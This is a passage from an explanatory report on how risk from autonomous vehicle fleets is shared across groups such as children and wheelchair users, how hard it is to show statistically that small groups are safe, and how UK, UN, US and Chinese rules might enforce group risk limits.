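Berkey also suggests that pedestrians and cyclists should bear less risk than people in vehicles, because they impose little or no risk on others. This does not help choose between Designs 1 and 3, since everyone killed in the example is a pedestrian. The suggestion would count against a fleet that protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians.

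Another defence of unequal risk is that everyone gains compared with the present. Berkey agrees that this would be better than no improvement, but he doesn't accept it as a justification if another option offers at least as much total benefit and distributes it more fairly. Design 3 narrowly misses that condition, and Design 1 doesn't make everyone safer anyway.

Menon and Alexander also consider consent. They cite a study in Singapore in which people likely to benefit from automated vehicles, such as those with high incomes, were more willing to accept the risks. Surveys of likely customers are therefore weak evidence that other people consent. But requiring consent would also rule out ordinary traffic because, as Menon and Alexander acknowledge, pedestrians never explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers.

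They argue that developers should at least tell the public when they have traded one group's safety against another's. The developer of Design 1 would have to disclose that the design makes streets more dangerous for children and wheelchair users. Disclosure would let those groups object before the regulator decided, though it would not make the design fair.

Menon and Alexander also explain that the ALARP duty may not settle the choice, because several designs can satisfy it while distributing risk differently. For example, more sensitive detection misses fewer pedestrians but causes more false alarms and sudden braking. They describe two ways to share risk fairly: reduce every risk to the same level, as Design 2 does, or by the same amount. Design 3 does neither. It reduces the yearly risk by 12 per million for adults, 10 for wheelchair users and 2 for children.

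### Equal risks and large accidents

Spreading risk equally can conflict with avoiding disasters. Ralph Keeney studied this problem for projects such as power plants. In these projects, a small group often bears the risk while another receives the benefit, according to *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*. In 1980 he proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for equal risks implies a preference for gambling on the number of deaths.

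A case with two people shows why:

- Unequal risks: one person is certain to die and the other is safe, so there is exactly one death.
- Equal risks: each person has an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two.

Both options average one death, but equal risks carry a 25% chance that both people die, which someone averse to catastrophes would want to avoid. If the two people's risks are independent and equal to p and q, the chance that both die is p × q. For a fixed total risk, that chance is highest when p and q are equal.

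*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* found that most people were averse to catastrophes rather than in favour of equal risks, at least in the kind of choice it tested. This weakens the claim that the public wants parity.

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* objects that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real disasters. If the two people drew lots to decide which of them died, each would face a 50% risk, but they would never both die. The result would still be unequal, because only one would survive. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* therefore distinguishes the fairness of risks beforehand from the fairness of the deaths that follow.

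For ordinary traffic deaths, Keeney's conflict hardly matters because the risks are so small. If an adult's yearly risk is 5 per million and a wheelchair user's is 120 per million, and the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 0.6 in a billion. If they shared the same total risk equally, that chance would be 3.9 in a billion. The conflict matters more for software faults that affect many vehicles at once.

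### Whether a group is entitled to its baseline

The no-group-worse-off rule sets each group's maximum acceptable risk at its present level. But wheelchair users in the city already face twice an adult's risk and four times a child's. A fleet could leave their risk at 40 per million, cut everyone else's almost to zero and still satisfy the rule.

The rule can also block a change that would make risks more equal. Suppose a software update raises children's risk from 10 to 11 per million and cuts wheelchair users' risk from 40 to 10. It would cause 0.15 more deaths a year among children and 0.3 fewer among wheelchair users. The rule forbids the update, even though it would reduce total deaths and help the group in greatest danger. Britain's draft principle might allow the update, because the principle rules out only disproportionate increases in risk.

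There are still good reasons to protect the baseline. People have chosen homes, schools and routes based on existing dangers, and a company that adds a new danger should have to justify it. The baseline also gives the regulator a fixed point of comparison. Without one, a developer could describe almost any transfer of risk as correcting past unfairness.

A baseline can serve as an upper limit without being the target. The European expert group that proposed the no-group-worse-off rule also recommended that vehicles adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, as Koopman and Widen point out. For wheelchair users, this would mean that the risk could be no more than 40 per million at launch and would have to keep falling afterwards.

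### Testing an order of application

A regulator could combine the rules in this order:

1. Reject any design that puts a group above the cap.
2. Reject any design that raises a group's risk above its baseline.
3. Require the developer to make each group's remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.
4. Compare the groups' rates, and investigate any large gap.

In the city, the cap rejects Design 1 and the baseline rule rejects Design 2, leaving Design 3. The developer would then have to look for further improvements. Halving wheelchair users' risk from 30 to 15 per million would prevent 0.15 deaths a year, which could justify spending up to about £2.5 million a year, using HSE's value per death and a multiplier of ten. Wheelchair users' risk would also be 3.75 times everyone else's, so the developer would have to explain the gap.

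A separate net-benefit test is unnecessary, because total deaths can't rise if the groups include everyone, their sizes stay the same and no group's risk rises. The first two steps can be applied in either order, since a design has to pass both. The cap is redundant in this city, where every baseline is below 100 per million. It matters when a group's baseline is above the cap, or when an AI system has no human predecessor to provide a baseline.

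The ALARP step has to apply to each group separately. If it applied only to the total, the developer of Design 3 could let children's risk rise to 10 per million and wheelchair users' to 40, which would add 0.4 deaths a year. The change would still count as an improvement if it reduced adults' risk by more than about 0.5 per million.

Each of the ethical views would reject part of this procedure:

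- Someone who wants to save the most lives would reject the first two steps, because they exclude Design 1. Berkey's priority for reducing total harm leads to the same objection.
- An *ex ante* contractualist would object to the baseline rule when it protects one group from a small increase at the cost of a much larger benefit to someone else. An *ex post* contractualist would add compensation for people who are harmed.
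- A prioritarian would replace the fixed limits with a weighted total, so that a large enough gain for worse-off people could justify a small loss for others.
- Koopman would add more requirements, including obeying traffic laws, driving defensively and not drawing passengers away from safer public transport. He would also want developers to remove hot spots, not just explain them.
- Menon and Alexander would require the developer to disclose any trade-offs between groups.

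The procedure is hardest to defend when Design 1 is the only fleet available. The regulator would have to reject it and leave human drivers on the road, which would mean 11.05 more deaths a year. It could instead grant a temporary exception, as HSE's framework allows for exceptional reasons, and set a deadline for bringing children's and wheelchair users' risks below their baselines. But if developers expected such exceptions, they would have less reason to finish Design 3 before launching Design 1.

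## Showing that a limit is met for a small group

Design 3 makes every group in the invented city safer than human driving does. Within a year, a developer could probably show that the city as a whole is safer, but showing the same for children could take most of a century. Small groups have few deaths even when their risk is high, so it takes a long time to collect enough data to judge their risk.

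### The rule of three

A group with no deaths does not necessarily have a low risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that after n operations without a given complication, its probability could still be as high as 3/n. After 300 such operations, for example, it could still be as high as 1%.

The same rule applies to deaths on the road. If each person's yearly risk is L and deaths are independent, the chance of no deaths in T person-years (one person exposed for one year is one person-year) is:

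P(no deaths) = e^(−L × T)

This chance falls to 5% when L × T is about 3, which gives:

T = 3 / L

A regulator that sees no deaths in 3/L person-years can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below L, in the sense that a fleet exactly at the limit would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. For the invented city, the rule gives these times:

| Group and limit | Deaths per year at the limit | Time without a death, full deployment | Time without a death, pilot with 1% of traffic |
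|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, human baseline (18.7 per million) | 18.7 | 2 months | 16 years |
| Children, human baseline (10 per million) | 1.5 | 2 years | 200 years |
| Wheelchair users, HSE's limit (100 per million) | 1 | 3 years | 300 years |

Comparing wheelchair users with their own baseline of 40 per million would take 7.5 years at full deployment. The pilot figures assume that exposure scales with traffic, but a pilot on the streets around a rehabilitation hospital would expose more wheelchair users and take less time.

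*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes this calculation for miles driven. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles by then.

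Waymo's driverless cars have since driven 271 million miles, still too few to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Pedestrians make up nearly a fifth of US road deaths, so the equivalent test for pedestrians would take about 1.5 billion miles. Wheelchair users account for 2% of pedestrian deaths in the invented city under human driving, and the test for a group with that share would take about 73 billion miles.

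Waymo's results in Atlanta show that a record with no serious crashes can be too short to prove that a fleet is safer than human drivers. Its vehicles drove 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. Waymo lists this as a 100% reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take 13.6 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that the fleet's crash rate is below the human rate.

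### Safe fleets also have deaths

Design 3's risk to wheelchair users is 30 per million, less than a third of HSE's limit. It would still kill an average of 0.9 wheelchair users in three years, so it has only a 41% chance of passing the no-death test. A fairer test would allow some deaths but last longer. A test that allows three deaths has to run until a fleet at the limit would be expected to cause 7.8 deaths to keep the same 95% confidence.

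| Group and limit | Chance that Design 3 passes the no-death test | Test that Design 3 would pass about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city, human baseline | 27% | At most 8 deaths in 9 months |
| Children, human baseline | 9% | At most about 120 deaths in 94 years |
| Wheelchair users, HSE's limit | 41% | At most 3 deaths in 7.8 years |

It is almost impossible to confirm a small improvement for a small group by counting deaths. The test for children takes so long because Design 3 reduces their risk only from 10 to 8 per million. If it halved their risk to 5, about 13 years would be enough.

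The 95% level is a convention, and a regulator could choose another. With 80% confidence, the no-death test for wheelchair users takes 1.6 years instead of 3. For a given amount of data, lowering the confidence level wrongly rejects fewer designs that meet the limit but wrongly approves more that exceed it. Design 3's chance of passing rises from 41% to 62%, while the chance for Design 1, which exceeds the limit, rises from 3% to 14%.

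The regulator could decide how strict the test should be by comparing the harm from each mistake. If it wrongly rejects Design 3 and keeps human drivers, about 10.5 more people die each year. If it wrongly approves Design 1, 0.8 more wheelchair users die each year than under human driving, but 11 fewer people die in the city as a whole. Comparing total deaths would therefore always favour a lenient test, and the net-benefit test would in effect replace the cap. For the cap to have an effect, the regulator has to judge a wrong approval by the harm to the group. It can accept a higher chance of wrongly approving a design if it can withdraw the fleet quickly.

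Upper limits can also mislead a regulator who compares or combines them. If neither adults nor wheelchair users had any deaths in a year, the rule of three would put the risk below 3.6 per million for adults and below 300 per million for wheelchair users. The 84-fold difference comes entirely from the sizes of the groups. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare risks can give incoherent results, and that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism.

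### Checking many groups

Suppose a regulator searches 20 groups for signs of excess harm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each. If the fleet is safe for all of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the permitted error by the number of groups, which gives 0.25% each, but it also makes real harm harder to detect.

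If the developer has to show that every group is below its limit, one failed test is enough to block the fleet, so checking more groups makes wrong rejections more likely, but not wrong approvals. A fleet with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require a 98.9% chance of passing each test, and the test for wheelchair users would then take 18 years instead of 8.

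A regulator could therefore require proof that the limit is met for a short list of groups, chosen in advance for their vulnerability, and search the other groups for warning signs. If the regulator found a warning sign in a group, it could test that group again on new data.

Estimates for small groups can also be alarming but unreliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examined disagreements between medical prediction models, using data from more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. A subgroup defined by age and heart disease had a high estimate, but it was too uncertain to classify as high priority. Only the broader group of heart patients had enough data. The study recommends reporting each test's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) along with the estimate.

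### Testing while the fleet operates

No regulator would wait eight years before looking at the results. But running an ordinary significance test every month and acting on the first alarming result produces too many false alarms, because each test is another chance for random variation to look like a real problem. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values, which remain valid however often the regulator checks the results.

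An e-value works like the winnings from a bet against the claim that a fleet is safe. If the claim is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, and someone who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. To test whether wheelchair users' risk is at or below their baseline of 40 per million, a regulator could bet that it is 120:

e-value = 3^(number of deaths) × e^(−0.8 × years)

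Each death triples the e-value, and each year without one reduces it by 55%. Four deaths in 18 months would give an e-value of 24, enough to raise the alarm. But if Design 1 replaced all the city's traffic, the alarm would take about six and a half years on average to go off, and about eight wheelchair users would have died by then. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the e-value would have to reach 400, which would take about 12 years.

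*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to reports of harm as they arrive, comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. The paper tries this method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. It checks 29 groups defined by age and sex for any with more than twice its expected share of reports. One version of the test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021. The Bonferroni correction for testing many groups added relatively little delay.

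Vehicle deaths would accumulate much more slowly. The method also detects harm sooner in the larger of two equally harmed groups, and it depends on assumptions about how likely each group is to report harm. For example, if no group is more than 25% more likely than average to report harm, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

A group's share of deaths can also rise while its members become safer. Wheelchair users account for 2% of deaths under human driving and nearly 4% under Design 3, even though it cuts their risk by a quarter. A test based on shares therefore suits a parity criterion better than a cap or a no-group-worse-off rule.

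### Injuries and near misses

Injuries are more common than deaths, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo already had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments, though human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance.

A regulator that counts injuries or collisions instead of deaths needs to know how often they are fatal, which varies between groups. In the breakdown of Design 1's risks, a collision kills 10% of adult pedestrians and 40% of wheelchair users. A cap of 100 deaths per million therefore allows 1,000 collisions per million adults but only 250 per million wheelchair users, or 2.5 a year in the city. A test that required no collisions with wheelchair users would take 1.2 years, compared with 3 years for one that required no deaths. A regulator that mistakenly applied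 the adult limit to wheelchair users would allow ten collisions a year, which would kill four people. Airbag deployments are even less suitable as a substitute for deaths, because hitting a pedestrian rarely triggers an airbag.

Near misses are more frequent still, but a vehicle's records may leave out the worst ones. If the software fails to detect a wheelchair user, the vehicle doesn't brake and may record nothing unusual, so a fleet with poor detection could appear to have fewer near misses. Reviewing a random sample of footage would catch some of these cases.

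Records also need to distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can either intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. If the records count both types together, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Classifying an intervention is difficult because someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

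### Dummies and simulation

A developer can test detection on a closed track, using dummies of different heights, in different postures and in different types of wheelchair. This is a good way to find large gaps before anyone is hurt, but it can't show that a fleet meets the cap. Under Design 1, meeting the cap for wheelchair users requires a miss rate of at most 1 in 120,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 360,000 independent trials without a miss. A test of 300 trials without a miss shows only that the miss rate is below 1%. Repeating a trial with the same chair in the same light adds even less, because the results are not independent.

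Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of thousands of trials. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because human drivers had caused all these crashes, the reconstructions cannot show how often the software would cause a new kind of crash, such as hitting someone in a type of wheelchair it doesn't recognise.

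A simulator's errors can also be larger than the risk it is meant to measure. If it wrongly shows the vehicle detecting a wheelchair in 1 in 10,000 encounters, the regulator can learn very little from a simulated miss rate below 1 in 120,000. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that such tests need a firmer statistical basis, including for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains.

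### Combining cities, operators and software versions

If 50 cities like the invented city used the same fleet, the no-death test for wheelchair users would take 22 days at full deployment, or six years with 1% of traffic. But the combined result could hide one city with few kerb ramps and a much higher risk. Combining data from different operators can also hide a bad company's record behind a good one's, because their sensors and software differ.

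Excluding cities can also affect the result. In a 2025 update, Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons and its combined total because it had driven too few miles there. It combines software versions because analysing them separately would reduce statistical power. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring past benefit, but it provides weaker evidence about the current version.

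Evidence from one setting can count partly towards another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few beliefs and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. In its example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less.

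*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a more extreme case. A vehicle had driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the assessor was 80% confident that a second city was safer than the first. The vehicle still needed another 69 million miles without a death in the second city to support a claim that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence is harder to justify for a small group, because a city with quieter roads on average can still have worse pavements for wheelchair users.

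### Borrowing evidence from other groups

Statistical models can also use data from larger groups to improve the estimates for small ones. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine each group's own result with a prediction based on the others:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × prediction

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² measures how much groups really differ from their predictions, and d measures the random error in the group's own result. A small group has a large d, so the model relies mostly on the prediction. Kawano and colleagues tested the method on a language-model benchmark and on users' ratings of AI conversations, where they knew every true result, and found it more accurate than using each group's data alone.

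A model that combines a group's own data with predictions from other groups' results could miss a danger to an unusual group. Suppose six wheelchair users die in the city in five years, a rate of 120 per million, while the other groups' results predict 10 per million. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 20 per million, the model gives wheelchair users' own data a weight of only 14%. It estimates 26 per million, which is below both HSE's limit and the human baseline.

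Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists as an open problem how to borrow data across groups without erasing the rare ones. A better model would include facts about the group, such as how long its members take to cross the road and how often a collision kills them. The regulator should also see the group's raw result beside the modelled one.

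### Recording exposure and group membership

All these calculations require the number of people exposed and the group each victim belonged to. Even total mileage can be uncertain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate Waymo's mileage in four cities from the company's announced milestones. Its plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles gave crash rates from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles.

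Cameras on the vehicles could record how often the vehicles encounter members of each group. Software could label all the footage, and people could check a random sample to correct for the software's errors. Suppose the software labels 0.8% of pedestrians as wheelchair users. In a sample of 10,000 pedestrians, reviewers find 100 wheelchair users where the software found 80. The corrected share is 0.8% plus 20/10,000, or 1%. The sample has to come from all the footage, not just from moments when the software detected someone, or it will leave out the people the software missed.

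Footage chosen because of complaints or crashes would be misleading. Kawano and colleagues show the same problem with ratings of AI conversations. When they sampled responses users had rejected about twice as often as other responses, the resulting bias remained no matter how large the sample was.

Where cameras are unavailable, travel surveys can record how often people cross roads and whether they use a mobility aid. Another method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates who was on the road from crash records, by treating people who did not cause their crash as a rough sample of everyone present. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses this method to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. The method works poorly for finding detection gaps, because a group that the software often misses will be overrepresented among blameless victims and so will seem more exposed than it is.

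A crash form could record each victim's age and any mobility aid. Where police forms omit these, the operator or an investigator could ask the injured person or check hospital records, if the law permits. Incomplete records make a fleet look safer than it is. If a third of wheelchair users' deaths are recorded only as "pedestrian", a true rate of 120 per million looks like 80 and seems to meet the cap.

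### Decisions before the evidence is complete

A regulator has to decide whether a fleet may start operating long before there is enough data for a significant result.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a fleet in stages. Each stage is small enough to keep the risk acceptable, and safe operation in one stage supports moving to the next. If a fleet carried 1% of the invented city's traffic, it would kill only one wheelchair user every ten years, even if it were ten times as dangerous to them as HSE's limit allows.

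Deploying in stages limits the harm per year, but it doesn't reduce the total harm involved in learning from deaths. A fleet exactly at the limit would kill three people on average during the no-death test, whether the test took three years at full deployment or 300 years at 1%. A small pilot is also very likely to have no deaths, since Design 1 would have a 99% chance of killing no wheelchair users in a year at 1% of traffic. The decision to expand should therefore depend on faster evidence from the pilot, such as how late the vehicles detect wheelchair users in a random sample of encounters.

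Restricting where vehicles operate can reduce risk immediately. If half of wheelchair users' dangerous encounters happen on streets without kerb ramps, keeping Design 1 off those streets could cut their risk from 120 to 60 per million, provided the human drivers who replaced it there didn't add risk of their own. But the fleet would collect no evidence about the streets where wheelchair users most need protection, and people living there would lose the service.

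Who bears the burden of proof matters most for the smallest groups. Suppose the regulator could act only after showing, with 95% confidence, that wheelchair users' risk exceeded 100 per million. In one year at full deployment, that would take four deaths. Design 1 would cause that many only 3% of the time, so the regulator would nearly always have to let the fleet continue. But if the developer had to prove compliance from deaths alone, it could never start deployment.

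A workable compromise is to require the developer to estimate each step from exposure to death for every group on the regulator's list, and to assume the worst plausible value where data are missing. The developer would then have a reason to collect the data. It could also make its claim easier to prove by making a step less dangerous. If lower speeds near crossings reduced the share of wheelchair users killed in a collision from 40% to 10%, the highest miss rate that met the cap would rise from 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 30,000. Demonstrating the required rate would then take 90,000 trials without a miss instead of 360,000.

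## Enforcing risk limits through approval, monitoring and withdrawal

A limit protects people only if a regulator can refuse, restrict or withdraw a system that exceeds it. Safety regulators have five main tools for this, usually applied in the following order:

1. General duty: the law makes the operator responsible for safety without specifying every precaution. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, a company on trial for doing too little has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.
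2. Safety case: before starting, the operator submits a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
3. Licence: the regulator gives permission, often with conditions such as where the vehicles may drive.
4. Reporting: the operator regularly sends performance data and promptly reports serious incidents.
5. Suspension: the regulator restricts or stops the activity until the operator corrects the problem.

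None of these tools protects a small group automatically. A safety case for Design 3, the fleet that makes every group in the invented city safer, could use only the city's average risk without mentioning wheelchair users. If the regulator required a separate claim for each vulnerable group, the developer would have to argue that wheelchair users' yearly risk is 30 per million, below their baseline of 40. The developer would need evidence for each step from exposure to death, such as street surveys, detection tests and injury records. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step, for example because the detection tests used only one type of wheelchair.

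The regulator can use incident reports to check whether the safety case was right. If the developer predicted one collision a year with a wheelchair user and four happen in six months, the regulator has good reason to reopen the safety case.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for approval, monitoring and withdrawal, but it sets no numerical risk limit to enforce through them. A self-driving vehicle needs type approval, which covers technical standards, and then authorisation, which confirms that it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator oversees the journeys.

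Once vehicles are on the road, the government can demand data, issue compliance notices and fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a criminal offence.

A statement of safety principles will set the standard of safety, and the Department for Transport published a draft of it in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles*. Under the Act, the statement should aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. Neither aim mentions particular groups, so any protection for them has to come from the principles.

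Most of the ten draft principles describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Three bear on how risk is shared or measured:

- Principle 6: vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
- Principle 7: vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. It mentions children, older adults and disabled people.
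- Principle 10: comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

These principles are weaker than HSE's individual limit. The Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to them when deciding on an authorisation, which seems to allow the authorisation of a vehicle that fails to meet one of them. The Secretary of State must also publish a yearly assessment of how the whole self-driving fleet performs against the principles. This assessment could reveal a rising risk to one group, but it would not automatically lead to a suspension.

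The department declined to set a numerical target, partly for lack of data and partly out of concern that a target could be too high to achieve and so delay the benefits of the technology. Its tests of driving behaviour would use a framework that government agencies adapted from the one driving examiners use. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to make the roads safer overall.

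That expectation is reasonable for the average road user but less so for a small group, because a vehicle could pass a driving test without encountering a single wheelchair user. The department's objections also apply mainly to using a target to grant authorisation. Collision data that arrive too late for that decision can still show when to review it.

### Responses to the call for evidence

The department had asked for evidence between June and September 2025. Its summary of the 80 responses, also titled *Automated vehicles*, reports that 59 respondents answered the question about a safety principle on equality and fairness. Of these, 85% wanted one and 10% disagreed. Some opponents argued that the coming UN rules already covered fairness, and others that fairness was not relevant to road safety.

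This support is strong, but it comes from a small and self-selected sample. The department counted 65 organisations among the respondents, including nine from insurance and seven vehicle or technology companies, but no disability groups.

Respondents still questioned whether vehicles would recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs or people who move in unusual ways, and pointed out that children could be harder to detect because they are short. Some were concerned that developers do not test on dummies with diverse appearance and behaviour.

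Several respondents wanted incident data broken down by type of road user, and some wanted it to include characteristics that equality law protects, such as age and disability. Many also wanted companies to report near misses. Some industry respondents opposed reporting near misses, arguing that they were not a useful or practical measure. A couple wanted the government to aggregate and anonymise company data. That would protect companies from misleading comparisons, but it could also hide one operator's poor record with a particular group.

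The department says it will consider these points when it designs its monitoring. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. The final statement needs Parliament's approval, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### What "disproportionate" could mean in numbers

The draft gives no definition, so the table applies four possible ones, with illustrative thresholds, to Design 1, the fleet that cuts total deaths but endangers children and wheelchair users. The last column applies them to the software update from the discussion of baselines, which raises children's yearly risk from 10 to 11 per million but cuts wheelchair users' risk from 40 to 10.

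| An increase is disproportionate if | Children, Design 1 | Wheelchair users, Design 1 | Children, software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's risk rises by more than a quarter | 50%: yes | 200%: yes | 10%: no |
| The group's yearly risk rises by more than 10 per million | 5: no | 80: yes | 1: no |
| It prevents fewer than ten deaths in other groups for each death it adds | 16.8: no | 15.8: no | 2: yes |
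| It happens while the city's average risk falls | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the added deaths with the deaths prevented gives the worst results. It allows Design 1, because the large number of adults makes almost any harm to a small group look proportionate, but it forbids an update that helps the group in greatest danger. The result also depends on whether the regulator considers the groups separately. Design 1 would fail if the regulator combined children and wheelchair users, because it prevents 12.6 adult deaths and adds 1.55 deaths across those two groups, a ratio of only 8.1.

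A percentage limit works better here but, like a parity ratio, could flag trivial differences when risks are tiny. The department could therefore define an increase as disproportionate if it exceeds both a quarter of the baseline and 1 per million. Under this rule, it would reject Design 1 and allow the software update.

The baseline would have to stay fixed. If the regulator compared each update only with the previous version, five successive 20% increases would all pass, although together they would raise children's risk from 10 to almost 25 per million.

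### The UN regulation on automated driving

British type approval will also use new UN rules. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

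Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, participating countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected.

The standard requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers can choose how to show this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard. They could model a reference driver, compare behaviour or combine methods, and the guidance would not presume that any approach is better. A manufacturer could therefore choose a method that provides little evidence about children's safety.

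The rules rely on the manufacturer's organisation and evidence more than on fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, describes the main requirements:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits.
- It submits a safety case to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.
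- It describes the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, including the other road users it will meet.
- It monitors vehicles in service, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities.

Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. One of its general requirements is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No manufacturer could guarantee this, and the requirement does not cover collisions that someone else causes but a better system would avoid.

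Neither Sidley's analysis nor the summary of the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions a duty to report results by group. The guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences", so a field for the victim's age or mobility aid would be easy to add. But the guidance cannot create new obligations, so making the field compulsory would probably require changing the regulation or national law. In the meantime, an approval authority could use the manufacturer's description of other road users to ask for separate evidence on children and wheelchair users.

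A new UN working group will offer an opportunity to change the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as due to start work in December 2026 and deliver proposals by January 2029. Its agenda includes in-service reporting and early warning measures. The European Commission tested several such measures on driving data that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, which would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Distance headway does not measure risk to pedestrians, however, so a measure of how late vehicles detect them would need its own test.

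Two other points in the same documents suggest that group limits could become harder to enforce. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the developer's management processes, without requiring re-approval of each model update. Companies could then correct faults faster, but an update could also raise one group's risk before anyone outside the company had checked the change. Japan noted that investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident when a single AI model handles the whole driving task. An operator that cannot explain why its vehicles fail to detect wheelchair users will also find it hard to prove that it has corrected the fault.

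### The United States and China

In the United States, no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly on problems that emerge later.

NHTSA's most useful tool for monitoring self-driving vehicles is a crash-reporting order, last amended in 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The company must therefore report a minor collision with a child even if the child is unhurt, but it does not have to report a near miss.

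The US government helped to develop the UN rules but doesn't have to adopt them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country follows its own process and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its regulations. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA instead began to update its voluntary guidance and opened a year-long comment period. The proposed topics include safety cases, accessible design and monitoring after deployment. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

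China is taking a more prescriptive approach. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. Detailed tests are easier to enforce than a general safety argument, because an inspector can check whether a vehicle passed. But these tests protect children or wheelchair users only if they cover those groups.

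### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

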